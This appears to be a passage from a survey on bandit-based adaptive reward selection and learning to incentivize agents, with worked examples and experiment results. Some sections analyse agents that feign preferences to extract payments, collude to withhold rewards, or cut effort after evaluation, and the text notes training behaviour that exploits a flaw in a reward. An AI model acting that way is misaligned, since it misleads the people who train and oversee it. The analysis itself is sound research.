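*Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of cases between rested and restless bandits. Each arm is a point in a graph, and using an arm moves both it and any arm connected to it along their payoff curves. The bandit is rested if no arms are connected and restless if every pair is. For general graphs, finding the best sequence of arms is NP-hard even if the controller knows every curve. In the fully connected graph, an arm's payoff depends only on how many rounds have passed. A shared model is more complicated, because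 ten rounds under a lenient scheme would leave it in a different state from ten rounds under a strict one.

Sharing an agent saves a lot of computing. The main coding run had 80 rounds of 150 training steps, or 12,000 steps. If eight separate pairs divided those equally, each would get 1,500, while training all eight for the full length would take 96,000 steps.

In return, giving each scheme its own agent shows what that scheme achieves when used alone, including whether an early leader later levels off. Zhang and colleagues' regret guarantee, however, largely rules out such early leaders. It assumes that one candidate's cumulative score is at least as high as any rival's whenever the two have had the same number of trials, so no rival can lead it early on.

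Training a separate agent under each scheme can't show whether a sequence of schemes works better than any one of them. If adaptation helps because the agents need different rewards at different times, only a shared agent can benefit. A compromise would be to copy the shared pair at intervals, train each copy briefly under a different scheme and keep the best. All schemes would then start from the same weights, but each round would take up to eight times as much computation, and the comparison would favour schemes that work quickly.

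### How long to hold a scheme

Agarwal and colleagues argue for changing rewards slowly, drawing on two-timescale stochastic approximation, a theory of coupled learning processes that run at different speeds. If the slow process moves in small enough steps, the fast one stays close to its resting point, and the slow one can be analyzed as if the fast one had already settled. But a controller that jumps between profiles takes larger steps, so it has to hold each profile long enough for the models to settle again. With a fixed training budget, longer holds mean fewer trials.

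Agarwal and colleagues tested this trade-off with three schedules at nearly equal compute, using one random seed for each.

| Outer rounds | Steps per player in each round | Total steps | Average trials per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 150 | 12,000 | 5 |
| 80 | 75 | 12,000 | 10 |
| 160 | 38 | 12,160 | 20 |

The 40-round schedule produced the best final principal value, with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the other two. During training, it stayed close to the 80-round schedule, while the 160-round schedule stayed lower.

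This agrees with the two-timescale argument but is weak evidence for it. The final evaluation used 200 tasks with two answers each. If the variances were the same as in the earlier 200-task example, each score would have a standard error of about 0.046, not counting variation between random seeds.

Schedules that hold the rewards longer also give each player longer turns, because each round trains the solver against a frozen auditor and then the auditor against a frozen solver. The discount applies once per round, so at a constant 0.9 the controller's ten effective trials would represent 3,000 training steps in the 40-round run but only 760 in the 160-round run. Running the three schedules with a fixed profile would show how much of the difference comes from turn length alone.

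The best schedule gave the controller the least information, about five trials per profile. If the bandit's learning were the main source of improvement, so few trials should hurt. Holding a single profile for the whole run is the extreme case of this trend, yet the fixed profiles in the main experiment did worse than the adaptive controller. Either the best hold length lies in between, or the models may benefit from a mixture of profiles regardless of which ones the controller prefers.

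### Counting the effects of past choices

Standard regret compares a controller with the best single scheme, so a controller could match that benchmark exactly and gain nothing from adapting. Researchers who study changing payoffs often use a dynamic benchmark instead, which picks the best arm in each round. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), a paper on tuning communication between processors, uses a dynamic benchmark on the grounds that regret against one fixed arm is meaningless when the best arm changes.

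The dynamic benchmark still ignores how a choice affects later rounds. Suppose a "drill" scheme pays the auditor so well for catches that it flags almost everything. The value in that round is 0, but the auditor gets better at finding errors. This skill fades after one round, so the normal scheme yields 0.6 in the round after a drill and 0.2 in any other round.

| Schemes applied | Average value per round |
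|---|---|
| Drill every time | 0 |
| Normal every time | 0.2 |
| Drill and normal in turn | 0.3 |

A controller that scores schemes one by one records 0 for the drill and credits the 0.6 to the normal scheme, so it eventually uses the normal scheme every time. Its regret is then zero against both the best single scheme and the dynamic benchmark, because the normal scheme has the higher value in every round. But its total value over 80 rounds is about 16, while alternating would have brought 24.

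Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define a measure that includes this loss. Write vₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the value in round t after the controller has applied schemes a₁ to aₜ. Standard regret adds up

vₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, b) − vₜ(a₁, …, aₜ),

which replaces only the current scheme with b and keeps the history as it was. Policy regret adds up

vₜ(b₁, …, bₜ) − vₜ(a₁, …, aₜ),

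which compares the controller with what would have happened if it had followed the other sequence from the start. In the example, the policy regret against alternating is about 8.

A controller can have low standard regret because it has damaged the agent. If one scheme harms the agent so badly that every scheme scores zero afterwards, no alternative scores higher and standard regret stops growing. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts.

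Policy regret is a more suitable benchmark, but it is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that if the agent's memory is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret below some constant per round. Their proof uses an opponent that punishes one particular first move for the rest of the game, and the player can't know in advance which move that is.

If the agent's response depends only on the current scheme and the previous m, the controller can hold each scheme for a batch of more than m rounds and treat the average result as one payoff. With EXP3 and batches of about T^(1/3) rounds, policy regret against the best single scheme is of order T^(2/3). A controller that knows m can also discard the first m readings of each batch, since the previous scheme still affects them. Agarwal and colleagues do something similar by measuring value only at the end of each round. But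 their models' memory may not be short. They set the usual penalty for moving away from the original model to zero, so nothing pulls the weights back after a bad profile.

Long batches also prevent the controller from alternating quickly, so it could never detect the drill's benefit. Arora and colleagues extend their result to comparison sequences that switch schemes, but the number of switches must stay fixed however long the run is.

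*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole block of actions as one arm. The algorithm uses the first actions in each block as a warm-up and learns only from the later payoffs, whose relevant history lies inside the block. Its regret against the best sequence of actions fixed in advance is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for an earlier method that explored first and then committed.

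This result requires the effect of past actions to fade geometrically and each payoff to depend on products of current and past actions. These conditions let the algorithm apply what it learns from one block to others. Even so, if each of eight profiles were a separate action and only the last two rounds mattered, the model would have 128 unknown parameters, too many to estimate from 80 rounds. Without such a model, the principal could try only 40 two-profile blocks in 80 rounds, fewer than the 64 possible ordered pairs. A principal with a specific sequence in mind, such as a drill followed by the normal scheme, could instead add that sequence to the menu as a single arm.

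## What can be proved when the agent has preferences of its own

A principal can get stronger guarantees if it knows why the agent behaves as it does. Economists usually assume that the agent values each action and picks the one worth the most to it, including any payment. Suppose an agent values two actions at 0.6 and 0.3, and the principal values them at 0.2 and 0.9. Without a payment, the agent takes the first action and the principal gets 0.2. If the principal offers slightly more than 0.3 for the second action, the agent switches to it and the principal keeps about 0.6.

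If the agent values action a at s(a), the least payment that moves it there is

π*(a) = (the highest s of any action) − s(a).

If the principal values the action at θ(a), it keeps θ(a) − π*(a). The highest s is the same whichever action the principal pays for, so the best choice is the action with the largest combined value, θ(a) + s(a). In the example, the combined values are 0.8 and 1.2. However, the principal initially knows neither s nor θ.

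### Finding the least sufficient payment

The principal could treat every pair of an action and a payment as an arm, but with payments in steps of 0.01 even two actions would give 200 arms. Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, learn the payments first and the principal's own values afterwards. They assume that the principal sees which action the agent takes. The agent knows its own values, which are fixed and lie between 0 and 1, and it never makes a mistake. The method has four steps:

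1. Offer 0.5 for one action and nothing for the others.
2. If the agent takes the offer, try a lower payment, and otherwise a higher one, each time halving the range that could contain the least sufficient payment.
3. After log₂T rounds, add 1/T to the top of the remaining range, to avoid ties, and repeat the search for the next action.
4. Run a standard bandit algorithm over the actions. Whenever it selects an action, offer the payment found for that action, and record the principal's value minus the payment.

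In the example, the agent accepts 0.5 for the second action, refuses 0.25, and accepts 0.375 and then 0.3125. After these four rounds, the principal knows that the smallest payment the agent will accept is between 0.25 and 0.3125. If the principal has 10,000 rounds in total, the search takes 14 rounds per action, and the final offer exceeds the minimum by at most 0.0002.

With a UCB algorithm in the last step, regret is of order √(KT log T) for K actions, about the same as in an ordinary bandit problem. Under these assumptions, not knowing the agent's preferences adds very little to the principal's regret, since the search contributes only order K log T. Scheid and colleagues also treat actions described by d features, with values linear in those features, and prove regret of order d√T log T.

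Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, infer all the agent's values together. In some rounds the principal offers random payments for every action. If the agent picks the second action when the offers are 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, then s(1) + 0.1 is at most s(2) + 0.5, so the agent values the first action at most 0.4 more than the second. The principal's estimate is any set of values that satisfies all such inequalities so far. The agent's choices reveal only the differences between values, which are all the principal needs to calculate payments. In the remaining rounds it offers the estimated payment plus a safety margin.

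Dogan and colleagues state a regret bound of order √(T log T), with constants that grow exponentially in the number of actions. The algorithm as printed seems unlikely to achieve this rate. It makes a random offer in round t with probability m/t, which for m = 4 gives about 35 random offers in the first 10,000 rounds and only about 9 more in the next 90,000. The safety margin shrinks as random rounds accumulate, so the principal would keep overpaying by nearly the same amount.

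### When the agent is still learning

If the agent makes one choice that goes against its preferences, the binary search can discard the wrong half of the range, and it never revisits that half. If the agent acts at random in 1% of rounds, a 14-round search has a 13% chance of including at least one such round. The search can also fail if the agent is still learning its own preferences.

Liu and Ratliff (2025) study both problems in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*. Their agent averages the payoffs it has received from each action, adds the payment offered for that action, and picks the action with the highest total. The smallest payment that will get the agent to choose a given action therefore changes as the agent learns. They measure regret against a principal who always knows the current smallest payment.

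The algorithm adds a check to the search. After each refusal, the principal repeats the last offer that the agent accepted. If the agent now refuses that offer, the required payment has risen above the search range, and the search stops. The principal then adds a margin for future changes in the agent's estimates.

The principal also has to keep paying for some trials of actions it has already rejected, because a single payoff can sharply change the agent's average for an action it has rarely tried. If the average is 0.5 after four payoffs, a payoff of 1 raises it to 0.6, whereas after 400 payoffs it would rise by only about 0.001. Without these trials, a neglected action could suddenly become attractive to the agent and upset the payments for all the others.

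To compare actions without seeing the agent's estimates, the principal offers a payment for each remaining action equal to the principal's own estimate of that action's value plus a constant. The agent then picks the action with the highest combined value for the two of them, which is the one the principal wants to find. To test an action, the principal adds a small bonus to its payment and eliminates the action if the agent still prefers another.

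If the agent also explores, the principal repeats each search enough times that at least one is probably undisturbed, and uses the median of repeated tests to decide which actions to drop. The principal needs to know an upper limit on the probability of exploration, which must fall roughly as 1/√t.

The table gives the rates without logarithmic factors or the number of actions. The last column gives each rate's value at T = 10,000, which shows only relative size because the constants differ.

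| Agent | Regret grows as | At T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its values and always picks the best | √T | 100 |
| Learns its values and picks the best by its own estimates | √T | 100 |
| Knows its values but sometimes explores | √T | 100 |
| Learns its values and sometimes explores | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| Keeps its own regret low in every period of constant payments | T^(3/4) | 1,000 |

The best earlier bound for an informed agent that explores was T^(11/12), or 4,642 at T = 10,000, from another 2023 paper by Dogan's team. The T^(3/4) rate comes from further work by Scheid's team and holds for agents whose own regret grows as √t. Liu and Ratliff point out that this assumption about regret excludes simple learners like theirs, because an agent can keep its regret low in every period only if it explores deliberately.

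No algorithm can achieve regret better than order √(KT) for any of the first four agents, so the first three rates are nearly optimal. It is an open question whether the principal must incur regret of order T^(2/3) when the agent both learns and explores. When values are linear in the features of the actions, Liu and Ratliff also get T^(2/3) for a learning agent that doesn't explore.

### When the principal sees only the result

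The requester in the proofreading example cannot pay for care, so each arm is a contract that sets a payment for each outcome. Ho and colleagues describe a contract by its increments, which are the extra payments for each outcome over the next worse one. With three possible outcomes (no page, a faulty page and a correct page), a contract has two increments.

The obvious approach places a uniform grid over the possible contracts and runs a bandit algorithm on the grid points. If each contract has two increments, a grid with steps of size ψ contains about 1/ψ² contracts. The regret from choosing among them grows as √T/ψ. If the best contract lies between grid points, the resulting loss can reach order ψT. The sum is smallest when ψ is about T^(−1/4), which gives total regret of order T^(3/4). Ho and colleagues prove that no uniform grid can guarantee a better rate, even in a class of well-behaved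 markets.

A grid is especially wasteful when the agent's response jumps. In the opening example, with steps of 0.25, the principal can offer 0.25, which fails, or 0.5, which leaves it with 0.4 instead of 0.6. Bandit methods for continuous arms usually need a known limit on how much the value can differ between two similar arms, and the principal has no such limit here.

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, AgnosticZooming, calculates for itself how much the requester's expected profit can vary within a range of contracts. It can do this because raising the increments never lowers the expected quality of the work or the expected pay. In the proofreading table, a 20-cent bonus produces work worth $0.75 per page for $0.15 in pay, and a 50-cent bonus produces work worth $0.85 for $0.425. Any bonus in between is therefore worth at most 0.85 − 0.15 = $0.70 per page to the requester and at least 0.75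 − 0.425 = $0.325. The difference, $0.375, is the "virtual width" of this range of contracts, and the requester can estimate it by trying only the two ends.

The algorithm starts with one cell that contains every contract. In each round it scores each cell by adding the average value so far, the estimated virtual width and an allowance for sampling error. It then randomly posts the highest or lowest contract in the top-scoring cell. Once the estimated width is large compared with the sampling error, it splits the cell in half along every increment. The algorithm tries promising cells most often, so it divides them most finely.

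The algorithm's regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) log T. The "width dimension" d describes how fast the number of wide cells containing near-best contracts grows as the definitions of "wide" and "near-best" tighten. If workers choose between high and low effort, their response to the bonus is smooth, and the requester's value has a single rounded peak, then d is at most 1/2 and regret is of order T^(3/5) log T. When T is 10,000 rounds, T^(3/5) is 251 and T^(3/4) is 1,000, but the logarithm and the constants could cancel that advantage.

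Ho and colleagues therefore also ran simulations, with uniform workers, identical workers and a mixture of two types. After 5,000 rounds, AgnosticZooming matched or beat a uniform grid in all three markets, whether the grid used UCB1 or Thompson sampling. The advantage was very large when the grid's step was small. With a step near the best size, about 0.08, the uniform grid did about as well, but a requester would rarely know that size in advance. For these runs, they replaced the logarithmic terms in both AgnosticZooming and UCB1 with small constants, so the tested algorithms differ slightly from those in the theorems.

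*Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) has since shown how much harder learning becomes in the worst case as the number of outcomes grows. With m outcomes, the best achievable regret is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For three outcomes this is T^(3/4), the same exponent as for the uniform grid, so zooming helps only in markets easier than the worst case. The average loss per round shrinks as T^(−1/(m+1)). To halve it, a principal needs 8 times as many rounds with two outcomes and 64 times as many with five, the number of outcomes in the coding experiment's table of values.

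A linear contract, which pays a fixed share of the value produced, avoids this growth because the principal has only one number to learn. According to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), the best regret rate for linear contracts is T^(2/3), measured against the best linear contract, which may be worse than the best contract overall. Learning can also be easier when the principal deals with the same agent repeatedly. In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, Poiani and Bernasconi (2026) study agents who choose between two actions and differ only in their cost of effort. They prove a tight regret rate of T^(2/3) when the agents can arrive in any sequence and √T when the same agent returns every round.

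Sreenivas and Larson (2026) apply linear contracts to language models in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. The agent secretly chooses a model and the number of tokens to spend on a task, and the principal pays it a share α of the value of the answer. Accuracy rises with tokens towards a ceiling M, with diminishing returns. Below some share τ, the agent spends no tokens. Above it, the agent produces accuracy M(1 − τ/α), of which the principal keeps the fraction 1 − α. The principal does best by paying a share of √τ. If τ is 0.04, the principal keeps 0.64M by paying 20%, compared with 0.54M at 10% or 40%.

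With two models available, the agent may switch abruptly to the better one when the agent's share passes a threshold. The best contract can be right at that threshold, where a grid can miss it. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then let a bandit algorithm choose among 21 shares for 3,000 episodes. The principal and the agent both ended close to the theoretical solution. However, the agent had finished learning before the principal began, so the principal faced a fixed response.

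### Agents that look ahead

An agent that knows the principal is learning may do better by hiding its preferences. In the opening example, the agent could act as if it valued the first action at 0.99 instead of 0.6. It would then refuse any payment below 0.69 for the second action. The principal would find this payment and offer it, since 0.9 − 0.69 = 0.21 is still more than 0.2. The agent would get 0.99 per round instead of about 0.6. The principal would calculate its regret as close to zero, because its offers would suit the preferences the agent pretended to have.

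Dogan and colleagues show that an agent can gain by pretending to have different preferences, and that a principal who sees only the agent's choices cannot prevent this. In one of their examples, the agent already prefers the action the principal wants, so no payment is necessary. By pretending otherwise, the agent obtains a payment of 5.5 and cuts the principal's value from 8 to 2.5. They argue that such an agent needs to know a lot about the principal's values and methods, and that agents rarely have this knowledge in practice.

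Delay can protect the principal if the agent cares less about later rounds. *Learning to Lead* analyses a principal who waits before using new information, so that a dishonest choice benefits the agent only much later. Suppose the agent discounts each round by a factor of 0.9 and the principal waits 50 rounds. A gain of 1 in every round after that is worth only 0.9⁵⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.05, to the agent now. If the agent refuses an offer of 0.5 for the second action, it loses 0.2 immediately, so it does better to accept. Delay does not help against an agent that values all rounds equally.

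When the principal chooses among several agents, it faces a different risk: the agents can earn more by withholding rewards than by competing. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) treat every arm as an agent that receives a private reward when picked and decides how much to pass on to the principal. Suppose one agent receives 1 per pick and another 0.8, and the principal uses EXP3. If they compete, the first must pass on slightly more than 0.8 to win nearly all the picks, so it keeps about 0.2 per round and the second gets nothing. If neither passes anything on, EXP3 picks them about equally often, and they earn about 0.5 and 0.4 per round.

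Braverman and colleagues prove that for every algorithm with low regret against arbitrary payoffs, there are agents who can collude in this way in an approximate equilibrium where the principal's average revenue per round goes to zero. The agents enforce the collusion by passing their entire reward to the principal if the principal starts to favour one of them. Standard regret stays low because no single agent was offering more. This result establishes that a bad equilibrium exists, but not whether the same algorithms also have good ones.

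Their remedy borrows from the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The principal first asks all the agents for their average rewards and pays them in a way that makes truthful reporting their best strategy. It then employs the agent with the highest average, on condition that the agent passes on the second-highest average in every round. If the agent fails to do so, the principal never employs it again. In the example, the principal receives about 0.8 per round. No mechanism can guarantee more than the second-highest average in the worst case. Because the principal does all its learning at the start, the mechanism fails if the agents' abilities change.

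Permanent dismissal is also dangerous when agents make mistakes. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2025) demonstrates this with a similar auction that permanently removes an agent after one bad result. Suppose three equally good agents are all honest, but each slips in 1% of its tasks. Each lasts 100 tasks on average, so after about 300 rounds the principal has no agents left.

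Esmaeili and colleagues assume that agents want to be picked often and to spend little effort, and that each sees only its own history. They prove that the long-run average reward from UCB and ε-greedy is then at least as high as the best honest agent's average reward, whatever the other agents do. Both algorithms quickly stop picking an agent whose results get worse. Explore-then-commit lacks this protection, because an agent can work hard during the test and reduce its effort once the principal has committed.

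Esmaeili and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with low regret in the ordinary bandit problem can always make full effort an agent's best policy whatever the others do, because an agent that is far ahead can save effort by only just beating its nearest rival. The remedy is more competition. Suppose the top agents can all deliver a result worth 1 and would average 0.7 without extra effort. Under UCB or ε-greedy, three such agents are enough to rule out any equilibrium in which the principal gets less than top performance in the long run. If nobody knows the top level in advance, they add a round of bidding. The new mechanism has an equilibrium that secures the second-highest level, and it keeps the guarantee based on the best honest agent.

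### Exploiting an agent that learns slowly

A principal can also take advantage of the agent's learning. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies "mean-based" agents, which rarely choose actions that have earned less in total than others so far. EXP3 and the exponential-weights learners in the solver-auditor game are both mean-based.

In their example, success is worth 1 to the principal and the agent has three actions.

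| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contract gives the principal 1/3 per round. One way to get this is to pay 2/3 for each success, which is just enough for the agent to put in full effort. The principal does better by paying slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing for the second half.

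By the halfway point, full effort and some effort would each have earned the agent about T/12 in total if taken in every round. Once the payments stop, full effort loses 1/2 per round and some effort loses 1/6. The agent therefore switches to some effort and stays there, because the total for that action takes the remaining T/2 rounds to fall to zero. The principal gets 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, an average of 5/12, which is 25% more than the best fixed contract.

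In this example, a changing contract provably beats every fixed one. The gain depends on how the agent learns and on the principal knowing when the game will end. If the agent has "no swap regret", meaning it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, no changing contract beats the best fixed one. Uncertainty about the length of the game also shrinks the principal's advantage. In some games the agent also does better under the changing contract than under the best fixed one, though in this example it ends with almost nothing.

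As with the drill scheme, a bandit controller would credit the wrong contract here. Just after the switch, paying nothing appears to be worth 1/2 per round, but its long-run value is zero.

### Agents trained by gradient steps

Most of these guarantees depend on the agent responding fully and at once. A model in training changes its behaviour gradually, at a speed that depends on how much more reward one action earns than another. Suppose the agent in the opening example is an exponential-weights learner that starts with a 1% probability of choosing the second action. With a payment of 0.31, the second action is 0.01 better than the first, and the learner needs about 460 units of training time to become equally likely to choose either action. With a payment of 0.5, the difference is 0.2, and the learner needs about 23 units. A barely sufficient payment is therefore a poor training reward,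 and a binary search that allowed the learner one step per offer would record slow learning as refusal. A developer also has little reason to seek the smallest sufficient payment, since training rewards cost no money.

Liu and Ratliff's learning agent is closer to a model in training, but it differs in two ways. It gives each new payoff less weight as it gains experience with an action, so its estimates settle, whereas a model trained at a constant learning rate keeps changing. It also keeps a separate estimate for each action, while a gradient step that makes one behaviour more likely can change many others. The limit on exploration may also fail to hold, because a language model that samples its answers at a constant temperature can keep trying inferior ones at a rate that doesn't fall as 1/√t.

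The results on strategic agents require an agent that gains from influencing later rounds. Ordinary training on each round's reward does not directly reinforce such influence, so the results apply more naturally to companies that sell AI services and want a customer's future business.

Ho and colleagues make the weakest assumption about behaviour, which is that a larger increment for an outcome makes a result at least that good more likely. Their proofs do not need workers to be rational. A developer could check this assumption for a single model by raising one reward and measuring the outcomes after training. The assumption can fail when two models respond to each other. In the solver-auditor game, for example, a higher reward for answers that pass leaves alignment unchanged and reduces auditing, so more wrong answers go unaudited. The principal's value can then fall as the reward rises,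 and the two ends of a cell no longer limit the value of the schemes between them.

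## Adaptive against fixed rewards in robot control and language-model training

Few of these theorems apply to a model in training, so the evidence for adaptive rewards there has to come from experiments. Unlike a fixed reward, an adaptive controller trains the agent on a mixture of rewards and learns which of them to use more. The mixture might help by itself, since behaviour that exploits a flaw in one reward may go unrewarded under another. A controller that picks rewards at random also uses a mixture but doesn't learn, so comparing it with the bandit isolates the effect of learning.

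### Choosing and weighting measures of text quality

Training a text generator to raise one automatic measure of quality tends to improve that measure and barely change the others. *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) therefore uses a bandit to choose which measure to reward next, though its models are small by today's standards. In the main task, a model read a paragraph and wrote a question to fit a given answer. The three possible rewards were ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written question; QPP, a classifier's probability that the generated and human-written questions mean the same thing; and QAP, the probability that a question-answering model gets the right answer from the generated question.

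Each measure is an arm, and EXP3 picks one as the reward for the next block of training steps. The controller then scores the model on validation data by all three measures. It rescales each score against recent history, with scores below the 20th percentile set to 0 and those above the 80th set to 1. In the single-bandit version, the payoff is the average of the three rescaled scores. The hierarchical version has three bandits, one for each measure, and each can choose any of the three rewards. At intervals, a simple rule activates the bandit whose measure has the lowest rescaled score, and that bandit's payoff depends only on its own measure.

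The last column of the table averages the three rewarded measures and three others that compare the output with human-written questions.

| Training reward | ROUGE-L | QPP | QAP | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 46.39 | 28.83 | 54.25 | 36.46 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 46.64 | 29.09 | 55.07 | 36.82 |
| QPP alone | 46.68 | 30.10 | 55.50 | 37.04 |
| QAP alone | 46.65 | 30.03 | 57.60 | 37.49 |
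| All three in fixed rotation | 46.75 | 30.03 | 56.51 | 37.31 |
| Random choice | 46.75 | 30.04 | 56.56 | 37.30 |
| Single bandit | 46.80 | 30.15 | 56.92 | 37.58 |
| Hierarchical bandit | 46.84 | 30.07 | 56.78 | 37.51 |

Both bandits beat rotation and random choice by small margins. Rewarding QAP alone did almost as well, and its plain average across the three rewarded measures was slightly higher than either bandit's (44.76, compared with 44.62 and 44.56). But a developer would have had to know in advance to pick QAP, since ROUGE-L alone was the weakest fixed reward. Random choice, which Pasunuru and colleagues report only in a footnote, achieved about three quarters of the single bandit's gain over supervised training.

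Human raters saw a clearer difference. On a five-point scale, they rated the relevance of 200 questions at 4.40 for rotation, 4.56 for the single bandit and 4.55 for the hierarchical one. In a second task, turning database entries into sentences, the ratings were 4.68, 4.79 and 4.81. For entries on unfamiliar subjects, the hierarchical bandit scored 3.68 and rotation 3.49. All these differences in relevance were statistically significant, while coherence hardly changed. The raters did not see output from random choice, but they might have scored it about the same as rotation, since the two had nearly identical automatic scores.

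The hierarchical bandit also produced an example of the optimal reward problem. When used to raise ROUGE-L, it relied heavily on QPP and QAP as rewards and did not favour ROUGE-L. The fixed runs are consistent with this, since rewarding QPP alone raised ROUGE-L at least as much as rewarding ROUGE-L did.

The rescaling works poorly when a model improves steadily, because each new score then lies above the 80th percentile of recent scores and the controller records a payoff near 1 whichever reward it has just used. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, instead used the improvement since the previous round as the payoff. They also changed the arms. Their controller, DynaOpt, always trains on a weighted sum of all the rewards, and each arm either raises one reward's weight or leaves the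 weights unchanged. A contextual version also uses the current weights and scores.

They tested these controllers on a language model that writes counsellors' replies to clients. One reward comes from a trained model that scores how well a reply reflects the client's thoughts and feelings back to them. The other two rewards are fluency and coherence. The table shows changes from the supervised model, averaged over five runs.

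| Method | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | −5.02% | +11.36% | +5.51% | +3.95% |
| DORB's single bandit | −3.03% | +9.54% | +5.42% | +3.98% |
| Fixed equal weights | +4.48% | +8.13% | +5.36% | +5.99% |
| DynaOpt | +7.80% | +7.03% | +5.02% | +6.62% |
| Contextual DynaOpt | +6.14% | +8.73% | +5.02% | +6.63% |

On this task, DORB's advantage over rotation almost disappeared. Training on all the rewards together mattered more than choosing among them well. Equal weights raised the average by about two percentage points over both methods that use one reward at a time, and adjusting the weights added only another 0.6 points. DynaOpt scored higher than equal weights on reflection but lower on fluency and coherence. Two counselling experts who rated 100 replies from one run also preferred DynaOpt for reflection, giving it 32.1 out of 100,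 compared with 28.3 for equal weights and 25.3 for DORB. Min and colleagues did not test weights that change at random, so the effect of the bandit's learning remains unknown.

More recent work also adjusts weights without a bandit. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses gradients to set the weights while a language model learns to reason. It reports better trade-offs between accuracy and other goals than with three fixed weightings. *SAW* (2026) changes the weights according to the stage of training. Gradients can give a controller more information per step than a single payoff, but a comparison with fixed weights can't show whether the weights changed at the right times.

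### Selecting reward functions for simulated robots

Robot simulators make the principal's value easy to measure, because a program can score how well the robot does its task. Zhang and colleagues used six tasks in *ORSO*: balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a ball on a table, making a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid run, and turning an object with each of two kinds of robotic hand. For the hands, the task score is the number of time steps during which the object is within 0.1 radians of the target orientation. A robot that starts by moving at random rarely gets the object that close, so it needs a more helpful training reward.

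Here each arm is a reward function written by GPT-4 together with a robot policy of its own. The best controller was "doubling data-driven regret balancing", or D³RB. It assumes that after n rounds of training, a candidate's total regret is at most d√n for some number d, so that its average score is at most d/√n below the best achievable score. The controller doesn't know d. It starts with the same small estimate for every candidate and repeats three steps:

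1. Train the candidate with the lowest d√n for one more round, and score its policy on the task.
2. Add d/√n and an allowance for sampling error to that candidate's average score. If the estimate of d is right, the best achievable score should not exceed this sum.
3. If some candidate's average, minus its own allowance for error, is higher than the sum, double the estimate of d.

Suppose two candidates have each had four rounds, with average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and d is 1 for both. Leaving out the allowances for error, the weaker candidate's sum is 0.2 + 1/√4 = 0.7. This is below the stronger candidate's average of 0.8, so the controller doubles the weaker candidate's d to 2, which raises its d√n from 2 to 4. The stronger candidate's d√n reaches 4 only after 16 rounds, so it receives the next 12 rounds. Each further doubling cuts a candidate's training relative to the others to a quarter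 of what it would otherwise be, but never to zero.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that no rival takes an early lead over the best candidate, which they call "monotonic dominance", and that the best candidate's average score never falls. Under these assumptions, the controller never doubles the best candidate's d, and each rival gets at most one more round than the best candidate. If a rival stays a fixed distance below the best achievable score, its number of rounds grows only as the square root of the best candidate's, ignoring logarithmic factors.

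Without this assumption, an earlier guarantee for D³RB still applies, but its bound grows with the square of the largest d the best candidate has needed at any point. If a good reward starts slowly, the bound can therefore stay high even after the reward recovers.

The experiments had computing budgets of 5, 10 or 15 full training runs to divide among the candidates. Each choice allocated one hundredth of a run, so the controller made at least 500 choices, compared with 80 in the main coding experiment. Averaged over budgets, menu sizes and random seeds, the selected rewards matched or beat expert-designed ones on the six tasks. At the largest budget, the average task score was 56% higher than with a naive method that trains every candidate for the same time. With one graphics processor, adaptive selection reached the experts' level about as fast as the naive method did with up to eight.

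Adaptive selection used more computing than the expert-designed rewards it was compared with. The expert-designed rewards had one full training run, while adaptive selection overtook them on average only with ten or more. However, the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which favored them. A stricter test would train the expert-designed reward ten times with different seeds and also keep the best policy.

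Simpler controllers such as ε-greedy and explore-then-commit also did much better than equal training, so much of the gain comes from giving poor candidates less computing, whichever rule is used. On the walking task with 96 candidates, Zhang and colleagues checked the choices by retraining a policy under every reward function with five seeds. The best reward function averaged 10.24, and D³RB had selected it in at least one run. Many others averaged about 5 or less. With differences this large, even a noisy score can identify the weak candidates.

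All of this requires a task score that the principal trusts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a score is hard to write for something like a "nice" gait. They suggest learning one from human preferences or using a vision-language model as the judge, but the controller would then inherit that judge's biases.

### Choosing a reward model without the right answers

*LASeR*, by Nguyen and colleagues, covers the case where no trusted score is available. Its four arms are reward models with about 7 billion parameters each. For every batch of 16 prompts, LinUCB picks one reward model to rank the language model's answers, and the language model then trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Llama-3-8B trained this way averaged 76.32% accuracy on three tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training with Zephyr, the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard, gave 74.87%,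 and random selection gave 74.74%. Qwen, another of the four, was the best fixed choice in hindsight, at 75.13%.

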